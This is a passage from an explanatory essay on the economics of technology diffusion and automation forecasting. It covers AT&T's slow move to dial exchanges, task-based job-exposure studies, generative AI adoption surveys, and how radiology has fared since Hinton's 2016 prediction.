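Numbering was a less obvious problem. In a large city, a caller asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but a dial had only ten positions. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name. It also had to supply new telephones and directories and teach the public to dial, through newspapers, radio, cinemas and demonstrations. Some customers resented doing the operator's job. The company now spent less on wages and more on equipment, and it needed a regulator's approval to change its prices.

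Exchanges needed temporary operators for the last months of manual service. Feigenbaum and Gross combined census records with newspaper reports of when cities changed over, and found that in cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half after the switch. The number of electricians also fell, while the numbers of clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers grew. AT&T's engineers had expected to need 70 to 80 per cent fewer operators, but they were planning for larger cities, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies kept many operators at work.

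### Why half a change may not pay

Feigenbaum and Gross present a model of this problem. A firm carries out several activities, and each combines a task of its own with one task common to all of them, such as switching. The cost of an activity is:

1 - (α/2) × (number of its two tasks automated) - β (if both tasks use the same technology)

Here α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the saving from doing both the same way, whether by hand or by machine. Suppose α is 0.20 and β is 0.15. With both tasks done by hand, the activity costs 0.85. Automating only the switching saves 0.10 but loses the match, so the cost rises to 0.90. Automating both tasks lowers the cost to 0.65, though the firm then has to pay for the equipment and changes in every activity.

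Automating the common task alone raises running costs whenever β is greater than half of α. A forecaster who knew only how much labour the switch saved would have expected AT&T to buy it much sooner. The model does not show how large β was at AT&T, and Feigenbaum and Gross did not measure it. Their evidence that it was large is the many other things the company had to change.

### Why the big cities went first

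After AT&T had a working method, it took another 59 years to convert the remaining exchanges. The main reason is that manual switching became disproportionately expensive as a network grew. Among n subscribers there are n(n - 1)/2 possible connections, so a city with 45,000 telephones has just over a billion, about 2,000 times as many as a town with 1,000 telephones. The city's operators had to reach more switchboard positions, learn more exchange names and pass more calls to one another.

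By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service. The share was 79 per cent for the next 50, 31 per cent for cities ranked 101 to 500 and 7 per cent for the rest. Cities where a larger share of young women worked did not switch to dial sooner, so a general shortage of labour explains little. The Depression and the Second World War slowed the work but were too short to account for the delay. In 1940 more than 40 per cent of Americans lived in rural areas, where one or two operators could run a small exchange quite well. Santa Catalina Island had only about 2,000 residents when it switched to dial.

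The first buyers of Strowger's equipment were a few independent companies. They used it especially in small rural exchanges where they could not easily staff a switchboard all night, so the machine let them offer a new service. A forecast that assumed large users always adopt first would have missed these companies.

AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly may also explain the slow change. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation encouraged investment in equipment, because the company could use that investment to justify higher prices. They also point out that Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991. But telephone service in both countries was a state monopoly, so the comparison provides little evidence of what competition would have done. They suspect that competition would have slowed the change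 by dividing customers among smaller networks, but concede that they have no direct comparison to test this.

### The productivity J-curve

A firm can look less productive while it is redesigning its work. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) attributes this to the way national accounts measure complementary investment. Statisticians count the hours that go into the investment but miss much of the valuable asset it produces.

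Suppose a workshop has 100 workers, each making one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and instead move machines, write procedures and train the others. Their work creates an asset worth 20 units, which adds 6 units a year to output from year 3. Productivity here means output divided by all inputs, including capital.

| Year | Goods made | Redesign work, in units | Measured productivity | Productivity with redesign counted |
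|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 106 | 0 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

In years 1 and 2, the statistician sees 100 people making 90 units and records a fall of 10 per cent. In year 3 the same 100 people make 106 units, and measured productivity rises by nearly 18 per cent. In the last column, the redesign counts as output while the workers are doing it, and as capital once it is in use. The extra 6 units are the return on that investment, so productivity has not changed. If the technology also brought a real productivity gain, the last column would rise, but the measured figures would still understate the gain at first and overstate it later.

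Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, for American computer hardware and software, corrected productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. The correction therefore adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over those 13 years. Because the gap widened, these figures illustrate the early, understated part of the curve better than the later rebound.

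Electrification can't have caused most of the fall in output per unit of capital in Devine's table. The figures resemble a J-curve, sinking until 1919 and then recovering by half in ten years. But well over half of the fall had happened by 1899, when the index was down from 100 to 69.9 and motors drove less than 5 per cent of machinery.

The J-curve also makes weak productivity hard for forecasters to interpret, because firms may be busy reorganising or may have wasted their money. To tell which before the results come in, a forecaster needs direct evidence of reorganisation, such as hours spent on training or the number of procedures a firm has rewritten.

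### How general is the lag?

Electric motors and telephone exchanges are two slow cases, and estimating an average takes a larger sample. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied substantially between technologies and between countries, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* covers 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy ones, in 139 countries and estimates an average lag of 41 years.

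These figures measure the lag from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, whereas the delays at AT&T came after arrival, when most users had yet to rearrange their work. AT&T's engineers were inspecting other companies' automatic exchanges in 1904, so the technology had reached the United States within 15 years of its invention, but the last manual exchange stayed open for another 74 years. The average also includes many poor countries that technologies reached late. Both differences make 45 years a bad estimate of the wait for an insurer in London.

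The shortening of lags over time gives some support to expectations of rapid change, but some of it may be an artefact, because a study published in 2010 could not have found a 45-year lag for a technology invented in 1980. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found a similar acceleration in a different measure. Differences between countries in the use of a given technology shrank by about 4 per cent a year on average, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

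The date a technology arrives in a country has also become a poorer guide to how much people there use it. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, fitted diffusion curves for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They treated each country's curve as a copy of a common one, shifted sideways if the technology arrived late and downwards if people used less of it. Over two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed in arrival times but widened in intensity of use. In a related paper, *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption*, they attribute about 40 per cent of the variation in income between countries to differences in intensity of use. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito add that technologies do not follow a logistic curve once the measure includes intensity. This limits how much we can learn from the S-curves fitted to hybrid corn about AI, which people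 may use for five minutes a day or for five hours.

Sceptics can object that historians write about electric motors and telephone switches because their slow spread needs explaining. Feigenbaum and Gross themselves list vaccines, antibiotics and hybrid corn among the technologies that spread quickly without much reorganisation. The international data only partly address this objection. They cover many more technologies and still show long lags, but Comin and Hobijn estimated lags for only 15 of the 104 technologies in the full data set. The data also omit failures, because a technology has to become fairly important before anyone compiles statistics on it in 166 countries.

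David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defended the parallel between electrification and computerisation against sceptics who thought the two had little in common. Comparisons within each case are a better answer to the objection that the cases were chosen because they were slow. New mills adopted electricity sooner than old ones, and big exchanges changed over before small ones. Choosing a slow industry to study could exaggerate the average delay, but it would not by itself create these differences.

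The two cases therefore belong in a narrow reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to supply a starting estimate. They are most relevant where a machine takes over a task that many other tasks depend on. Processing tax returns was such a task for the US Internal Revenue Service. When it replaced manual processing with computers in the 1960s, it had to create a new system of taxpayer numbers and move work from branches to central offices. A washing machine replaced a laundress with far less disturbance to the rest of the household.

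A forecaster can list the tasks that depend on the one being automated and ask which of them would have to change, but the list will probably be too short. For example, AT&T had been testing automatic switches for years before it found a way to put the names of its exchanges on a dial.

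## Forecasts built from lists of tasks

Most headline forecasts of automation start from a list of tasks. Researchers take O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations and nearly 20,000 tasks, and rate whether a machine could do the work. They then add up the jobs or tasks that a machine could do, or the wages paid for them. The total measures exposure (how much work machines could do) rather than use, but people often cite it in public debate as the number of jobs about to disappear.

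### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

The best-known figure comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which put 47 per cent of American employment at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers, using O*NET descriptions to label the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if it could not.

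They still had to rate the other 632 occupations. They argued that, with enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task unless it involved one of three bottlenecks: perceiving and handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They picked nine O*NET variables to represent these bottlenecks, including finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and how often people work in cramped spaces.

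Frey and Osborne then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the 70 labels from the nine variables. The classifier computes a score for each occupation and converts that score into a probability with the logistic formula that Griliches used for hybrid corn. Here the score replaces time in the formula, and the ceiling is 1. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88.

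They tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this 100 times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the first as more automatable about 89 per cent of the time. So the labels followed a consistent pattern, but the test can't show that they were right, because the same people's judgements supplied both the labels used for training and those used to check the predictions.

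The last step was to add up 2010 employment in every occupation with a probability above 0.7. These occupations had 47 per cent of the jobs, or about 65 million. Another 19 per cent had probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33 per cent were below 0.3. The 47 per cent is the share of jobs above a cut-off, not the expected share of automatable jobs. Taken literally, the probabilities imply an expected share of 39 to 70 per cent, depending on where the jobs lie within each band.

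Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. A first wave of automation would take most jobs in transport and logistics, and the bulk of office support and production work. Automation would then slow down until engineers overcame the bottlenecks. But they did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. They left out wages, equipment prices, regulation and public acceptance, which would largely determine whether an employer automates a task.

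### Rating each worker's tasks

One bookkeeper may spend the day alone with invoices while another spends half of it with clients. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz and colleagues, 2016) allowed for such differences by using an international survey in which workers reported what they did in their own jobs.

Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation. The survey used broader occupational categories than Frey and Osborne had, so each American worker matched several of these probabilities. They estimated how the probability varied with a worker's tasks, education, income, firm size and other characteristics, then used the result to judge which of the matching probabilities suited each worker best. They repeated both steps until the results stopped changing. The final equation gave each worker an individual probability.

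Only 9 per cent of American workers scored 70 per cent or more. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9 per cent, with national figures ranging from 6 per cent in Korea and Estonia to 12 per cent in Germany and Austria. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent chance of being automatable, but only 24 per cent of them worked with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople were given a 92 per cent chance, but only 4 per cent worked with neither.

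The lower figure is more believable for the share of jobs that a machine could take over entirely, since jobs usually include tasks that the machine can't do (radiologists do more than read scans). But part of the fall from 47 to 9 per cent may come from the cut-off for high risk. If 100 clerks are all given a probability of 0.72, all 100 are at high risk. If individual ratings instead put 80 of them at 0.68 and 20 at 0.88, the average is still 0.72 but only 20 are at high risk. A regression's predictions also tend to vary less than its data, which would move people out of the extreme bands even if their tasks hardly differed. Both studies also depend on the same 70 labels.

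Arntz and colleagues warned against reading even their own figure as a forecast of job losses. Firms often adopt technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and new technology creates jobs too. They cited a 2015 survey in which only 4 per cent of German firms had started or were about to start projects under "Industrie 4.0", the government's programme for connected factories.

### Employment since 2013

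The first of Frey and Osborne's two decades is over. Total employment in the United States is many millions higher than in 2013, so there has been no net loss of anything near 65 million jobs. But total employment is a weak test of their study, because Frey and Osborne did not forecast employment, and new jobs elsewhere could hide losses in the occupations they rated as risky. A better test would compare high-risk occupations with the rest, though it would still have to separate the effects of automation from those of trade and changing demand.

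Many of the office jobs in the predicted first wave still exist. A national survey in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found plenty of people working as bank tellers, data entry keyers and insurance claims clerks in 2025 and 2026.

The choice of bottlenecks has held up less well than the cautious wording about timing. Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace mainly low-skill, low-wage work, and used the public relations specialist as an example of someone protected by social intelligence. They noted that chatbots in an annual contest still failed to convince judges that they were human. In the 2025–26 survey, 80 per cent of public relations specialists used generative AI at work, but only 18 per cent of tellers and 8 per cent of receptionists did. Using a tool does not mean losing a job to it, so these figures do not refute the forecast, but Frey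 and Osborne seem to have misjudged which kinds of work the next technology would reach first.

Frey and Osborne had noted the same thing happening to others. In 2003, economists gave reading a scrawled cheque as an example of work that computers could not do, and within a decade engineers had largely solved the problem.

### Exposure to language models

In 2023, Eloundou and three colleagues applied the task method to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in a paper called *GPTs are GPTs*. They counted a task as exposed if a model could at least double a worker's productivity on it. At the claims desk, writing a letter that normally takes 30 minutes would count if a model cut the time to 15 minutes, but not if it cut it only to 20.

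The study used three versions of the score. The narrowest counts only tasks that a language model can speed up by itself. The broadest also counts tasks that would first need software built around the model, and the middle version gives those tasks half weight. According to *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), the study found that language models could at least partly automate about half of all tasks.

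Eloundou and colleagues stated that they were not predicting when anyone would adopt the models. Lee likewise describes their scores as a measure of potential rather than realised exposure. The scores also vary with the model used to produce them. The widely used set came from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, and Yin and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models produced notably different scores with the same method.

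### Adding the cost of the machine

Svanberg and colleagues asked whether automating an exposed task would save money. They chose computer vision, the analysis of images by computer, because its costs were better understood than those of other kinds of AI. In their model, a firm automates a task if a vision system could do it and would cost less than the wages of the people who do it now.

One example is a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled takes about 6 per cent of each baker's time, so a camera and a trained system could save about $14,000 a year. Developing, installing and maintaining the system would cost far more. The owner would also struggle to realise the full saving, because the checks add up to less than a third of one job, and it's hard to cut part of a job.

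For a full estimate, Svanberg and colleagues searched O*NET by hand and found 414 vision tasks in American businesses outside farming. They surveyed people familiar with the tasks about how accurate a system would have to be. Then they estimated what each firm would spend over five years on engineering, training data, computing and retraining. They discounted future costs by 5 per cent a year and assumed that the cost of computing would fall by 22 per cent a year.

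They use the term "minimum viable scale" for the point at which the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. In the bakery example, with the same discount rate, each baker's checking time is worth about $13,100 over five years. The system costs in the table are invented.

| Total cost of the system over five years | Bakers needed for it to pay |
|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 77 |
| $200,000 | 16 |
| $50,000 | 4 |

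A $1 million system would cost one small bakery far more than the roughly $65,000 it would save. If a software company builds the system and sells it to 100 bakeries of the same size, each bakery's share of the cost is only $10,000. Spreading the fixed cost over many customers can therefore make the system worthwhile without any improvement in the technology.

If each firm built its own system, only 23 per cent of vision tasks, measured by wages, would be profitable to automate. Svanberg and colleagues concluded that job losses from computer vision would be substantial but gradual. Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI*, which summarises the work, describes a first phase in which firms automate the tasks where it is already profitable, and a slower second phase that depends on lower costs or new business models. Frey and Osborne also expected a first wave and then a slowdown, but they attributed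 the slowdown to unsolved engineering problems.

The model compares a worker with a machine of equal ability and assumes that the firm can automate one task without changing the others. Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge that firms might eventually reorganise more deeply, but they do not model it. Leaving this out could bias the estimate in either direction, because reorganising added to AT&T's costs but also brought factories most of their gains from electric motors.

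### Cheaper starting points and partial automation

General-purpose models have changed the fixed cost since then. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) notes that firms increasingly start from a finished product or a foundation model, which is a large model trained for many uses. The model is accurate enough for some tasks as it is, but for others the firm still has to pay for its own data and further training. When thousands of customers share one service or AI agent, each pays only a small part of the development cost. The bakery might now need just a camera and a subscription, though someone would still have to set the system up and decide what happens when it rejects a sack of flour.

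Li and colleagues also consider firms that automate only part of a task. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm should stop when the next gain would cost more than it saves in wages. If an insurer can spend £100,000 to raise accuracy from 95 to 97 per cent and save £150,000 in checking, it should do so. If going from 97 to 99 per cent would cost £1 million and save another £150,000, the insurer should leave the remaining cases to its handlers.

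Li and colleagues estimate that about 11 per cent of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating when each firm acts alone, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply if one system serves the whole economy. The earlier study's estimate of 23 per cent came from a different model, so the lower figure does not mean that automation has become less attractive. Li and colleagues argue that partial automation will often be permanent, though it can also be a stage on the way to full automation. That follows if accuracy keeps getting more expensive at high levels. It is less certain for a firm that gets higher accuracy from a supplier's next release without itself paying for the improvement.

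### Comparing exposure with use

All of these studies estimate what a technology could do or what would be profitable. Bick and colleagues asked workers what they actually use generative AI for. They surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important O*NET tasks for their occupation. Workers marked the tasks that were part of their job, 4.7 on average, and then those for which they regularly used generative AI.

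Bick and colleagues surveyed a paid online panel and weighted the sample to match the government's labour force survey. People may not notice AI inside other software, so the results probably understate its use.

They used the survey to check the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and three others, against behaviour. A 2021 score by Felten and colleagues matches the abilities a job requires with what AI could do. Webb's 2020 score compares job tasks with patents, and a 2018 score by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock rates their suitability for machine learning. The table gives the share of the variation in adoption rates that each score explains.

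| Exposure score | Across occupations | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, narrowest | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, middle | 40% | 34% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, broadest | 50% | 44% |
| Felten and colleagues | 53% | not available |
| Webb | 23% | not available |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | 0.6% | not available |

Explaining half of the variation across occupations is a good result for scores that researchers produced years earlier. The narrowest score, which rated only the bare chatbot of 2023, ranked occupations badly, apparently because people use AI where products built around the models can help.

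Exposure is much less useful for predicting whether a particular person will use AI. A worker's exact occupation explains less than 18 per cent of the variation in individual use, and the best exposure scores explain about 9 per cent. The task itself explains about 11 per cent of the variation in whether workers use AI for it. Adding who the worker is raises this to 44 per cent, but age, sex, race and education account for very little of the increase.

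Bick and colleagues describe current use as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 per cent of workers use generative AI, but the share exceeds 70 per cent in only about one in six. The highest rate for any task is 61 per cent, for reading documents to gather technical information. In most occupations, then, some workers use AI while others do much the same work without it.

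### Where exposure misleads

Bick and colleagues also calculated the adoption rate that the broadest Eloundou score would imply for each occupation. The largest overestimates were mostly for clerical jobs.

| Occupation | Adoption implied by exposure | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
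| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 61% | 34% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Clerks often handle confidential records and follow fixed procedures, and they may gain little from finishing early. Teachers have more freedom in how they prepare lessons. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them. The figure for construction equipment operators is surprising and may be unreliable. The comparison included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, for which the standard error is about 11 percentage points, and operators who join online panels may be unusually comfortable with computers.

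The insurer's handlers resemble the fourth row. A forecaster who treated their exposure as a forecast of use would have expected nearly twice as many users as the survey found, and even the survey's figure includes anyone who regularly uses AI for any part of the job.

The gaps may narrow as people gain experience. Among current users, those who had started at least six months earlier used AI for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. Early users may be keener, so Bick and colleagues also looked at workers whose other tasks happened to be ones for which AI use is common. They estimate that a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI raises the chance of using it for a given task by about 5 to 7 points. This supports the idea that learning carries over from one task to another, provided that keen users do not choose jobs with more tasks for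 which AI use is common.

### Surveys and chat logs

AI companies also have evidence from conversations on their own services, which they classify by O*NET task. A task's share of this usage depends on how many people do the task, how many of them use AI for it and how many messages they send. Suppose 400 people write reports, and 10 per cent of them use AI for this and send one message each. Another 40 people write code, and half of them use AI for this and send four messages each. The log then contains 40 messages about reports and 80 about code, although twice as many people used AI for reports. The log also contains no information about people who did not use AI.

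Bick and colleagues compared the task shares in their survey with those in logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and found correlations of 0.11, 0.34 and 0.10 respectively. The correlations between the companies were little higher, at 0.08 to 0.38. The companies' users and methods differ, but much of the disagreement comes from a few broad categories. More than 15 per cent of the OpenAI messages were classified as editing written material, although only 2.4 per cent of American workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task.

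O*NET usually includes editing within larger tasks, such as preparing a legal document, and a classifier working only from the conversation usually can't identify the user's occupation. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a contract can therefore appear in the data as an editor. Several recent studies have used chatbot logs to estimate which occupations AI affects most. Their estimates will contain the same error wherever a study assigned general tasks like editing to the few occupations that O*NET lists them under.

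## Radiology after the 2016 forecast

Exposure scores cover hundreds of occupations and mostly don't include dates, but in 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a dated forecast about one occupation. He told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, because AI would soon do better. Ten years later, American hospitals have about a thousand AI radiology tools to choose from, but they are short of radiologists.

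### What Hinton forecast

The conference was called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, according to Data Skeptic. Hinton was a pioneer of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples and had recently transformed image recognition. The New Republic quotes him as saying that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years, then adding, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The deadline for his forecast was therefore 2021, or 2026 at the latest. Many retellings leave out the ten-year figure.

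Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room when Hinton spoke, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over image diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the first subject but not the second. The advice would follow from the prediction only if reading images was most of a radiologist's job, hospitals were free to let software do it, and faster reading did not lead doctors to order more scans.

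Hinton has revised the forecast several times. In 2023 he put parity with radiologists another 10 or 15 years away. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that he admitted he had spoken too broadly, saying he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In an interview that summer, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said he had expected AI to interpret most medical images within about five years, with radiologists checking the results. He thought he was wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession was. A factor of three would move the date to 2031, though he refused to be held to it.

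Hinton gave two more reasons in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said that cheaper reading leads to more scans, and that he had known too little about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who did not much like people and spent all his time interpreting scans. He still expected AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but did not know whether there would be fewer radiologists.

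The narrower version is fair to his claim about images, but it doesn't justify the advice, which makes sense only if he expected hospitals to need far fewer radiologists.

### Has AI overtaken radiologists at reading images?

Hinton was roughly right, and early, about AI's ability to detect single findings under test conditions. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists in benchmark tests on hundreds of diseases.

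Everyday practice has changed much less. In 2025 about 30 per cent of American radiologists used AI in their routine work, according to Issue Number One. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 per cent used it at all. Most tools check for one kind of abnormality, and radiologists read the rest of the image themselves. So even the milder forecast, that AI would interpret most images and radiologists would check the results, had not come true in the United States by either of Hinton's dates.

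Newer products are closer to what he described. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers First Read, Aidoc's tool for analysing chest X-rays and drafting reports. The designation, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), speeds up the agency's review but does not permit Aidoc to sell the product.

### What happened to the profession

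The figures in the table are for the United States. The figures on radiologists, vacancies, pay and caseload come from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. The number of residency places (specialist training posts) comes from Mousa, and the device counts come from Issue Number One and Knowable Magazine.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Active radiologists | up about 10% in ten years |
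| Job postings, May 2026 | 7,469, of which 1,470 had been open for over 60 days |
| Average pay, 2025 | $571,000, up 9% in a year |
| Residency places, 2025 | 1,208, a record, up 4% in a year |
| Radiology caseload | up 25% from 2018 to early 2025 |
| AI devices cleared for radiology | 25 in 2016, about 1,050 in early 2026 |

The number of radiologists is the weakest evidence here because it changes slowly. Training takes four years of medical school, a preliminary year, four years of residency and usually one or two years of specialisation. A student who started medical school in 2016 despite Hinton's forecast would be finishing about now. Most of the radiologists working in 2021 had chosen the field before the forecast.

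Vacancies and pay respond faster, and both point to a shortage. Mousa puts average pay in 2025 at $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the decade, so the real increase was probably closer to a tenth. Even that would have been unlikely if hospitals had needed fewer radiologists.

The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota took the forecast seriously. In 2016 its radiology department set up a group to assess the technology, and it now has an AI team of 40. By 2025 the clinic as a whole was using more than 250 AI models, and it had over 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than at the time of the forecast. Its experience shows that a hospital can invest heavily in AI and still want many more radiologists. This is not evidence that AI creates jobs for radiologists, because one rich and famous clinic can grow by attracting staff from elsewhere.

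### From the test set to the hospital

A model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points when researchers test it on images from another hospital, according to Mousa. Hospitals differ in their scanners, their patients and how their staff record diagnoses. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 per cent had been tested on data from only one hospital. Test images also tend to be easy, since researchers drop those that are blurry or have a disputed diagnosis. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. A careful hospital therefore has to check each tool on its own patients first, a complementary investment that the licence fee does not cover.

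The tools' narrow scope is a separate problem. A tool for chest scans might detect only lung nodules, so a hospital needs another to look for broken ribs. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 per cent of models but only a minority of the scans that American radiologists read.

Adding more tools also adds false alarms. Suppose a hospital runs 20 single-finding tools on each scan, and each wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal scans. If their errors are independent, 36 per cent of normal scans (0.95 to the 20th power) will get no flags. The radiologist has to investigate at least one false alarm on each of the other 64 per cent. Even if each tool wrongly flagged only 1 per cent, 18 per cent of normal scans would have at least one false alarm.

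Some radiologists find that AI tools make their work slower. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down, because someone has to work out which detections are real. Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan, told Issue Number One that AI gives him more decisions to make every day. Tools that complete a whole task are more welcome. A kidney specialist at the Mayo Clinic used to measure kidney volume largely by hand, and software now saves her 15 to 30 minutes each time.

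### How much of the job is reading?

A study of staff radiologists in three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching, so even software that read images instantly would have freed little more than a third of their day. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that when software takes over one or two of doctors' tasks, they spend more time on the others.

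This popular explanation probably doesn't fit the whole profession. A reader of Mousa's essay objected that many radiologists now work from home, reading images all day with almost no patient contact. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of the company Rad AI, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a single night shift. Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026) reports that the share of radiologists who do no interventional work (procedures such as guiding a needle by live images) rose from a third in 2008 to half in 2023. Radiologists like Hinton's former student seem to be a growing part of the profession, though he was a poor model for all of it. If other tasks were the main protection, we would expect radiologists who mostly read images to be losing work already.

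### Payment, licensing and liability

Payment rules protect even radiologists who only read scans. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, pay for an imaging study only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that saved radiologists' time by letting software report scans on its own would lose these payments.

The FDA also treats the two kinds of tool differently. The maker of an assistive tool, which leaves the final reading to a physician, must show that it performs as well as products already on sale. The maker of an autonomous tool must also show that it will reject images it can't handle. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few autonomous tools to have met these requirements. It may be used only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with that damage, and it must refer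 the patient to a specialist if the picture is poor.

Software that reads scans must also be insured. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of malpractice payouts in American medicine. A careless radiologist harms his own patients, but a fault in widely used software could harm thousands before anyone notices, and insurers dislike covering many losses at once. According to Mousa, standard contracts now often cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed. She also cites an "Absolute AI Exclusion" from the insurer Berkley, though it may come from another kind of liability policy.

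A vendor can remove part of this obstacle. The maker of IDx-DR promises to reimburse clinics for damages if the device makes a mistake when used as its label prescribes. Few makers of radiology software seem ready to do the same for a much wider range of diseases, but that is a commercial decision and could change quickly if the software became reliable enough.

Gans finds the survival of radiologists reassuring for other occupations, since theirs was so clearly at risk. Their survival is less reassuring if payment rules and insurers did much to protect them, because many occupations lack similar protections.

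### Computer-aided mammography

Payment rules can also spread a technology that does little good. In the 1990s companies developed software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, the breast X-rays used in cancer screening. Early trials found that radiologists were more accurate with the software. The FDA approved it in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists about $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with it, whether or not it found anything. A radiologist who read 5,000 a year this way would have earned an extra $35,000.

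By 2010 radiologists were using computer-aided detection software on about 74 per cent of American mammograms, although a study published in 2007 had found little benefit. The study covered 430,000 mammograms taken from 1998 to 2002 at 43 clinics in three states. The seven clinics that adopted the software performed 20 per cent more biopsies and found no more cancer. A later review of 27 trials and studies compared the software with a second human reader. With the software, radiologists called back about 10 per cent more women without finding more cancers, while a second reader found more cancers and slightly reduced the callbacks. Medicare stopped paying extra for use of the software in 2018.

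One reason for the failure may be that radiologists relaxed when the software marked nothing. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who used the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group who read the same films without prompts found 68 per cent. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed. The experiment was small and compared different readers, but Knowable Magazine reports a similar result with modern AI, whose wrong predictions sharply reduced the accuracy of even experienced radiologists.

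A forecaster who took the trial results at face value and knew about the $7 would have predicted adoption correctly but been wrong about the benefit. Payment still strongly affects adoption. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports on AI that analyses plaque in the heart's arteries. Private insurers began covering it widely in October 2025, and it got a permanent billing code in January 2026. Its share of relevant heart scans rose from 1.90 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 7.09 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. MedScout sells market data to device companies, and its figures measure billing, not whether patients did better.

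### Faster reading, more scans

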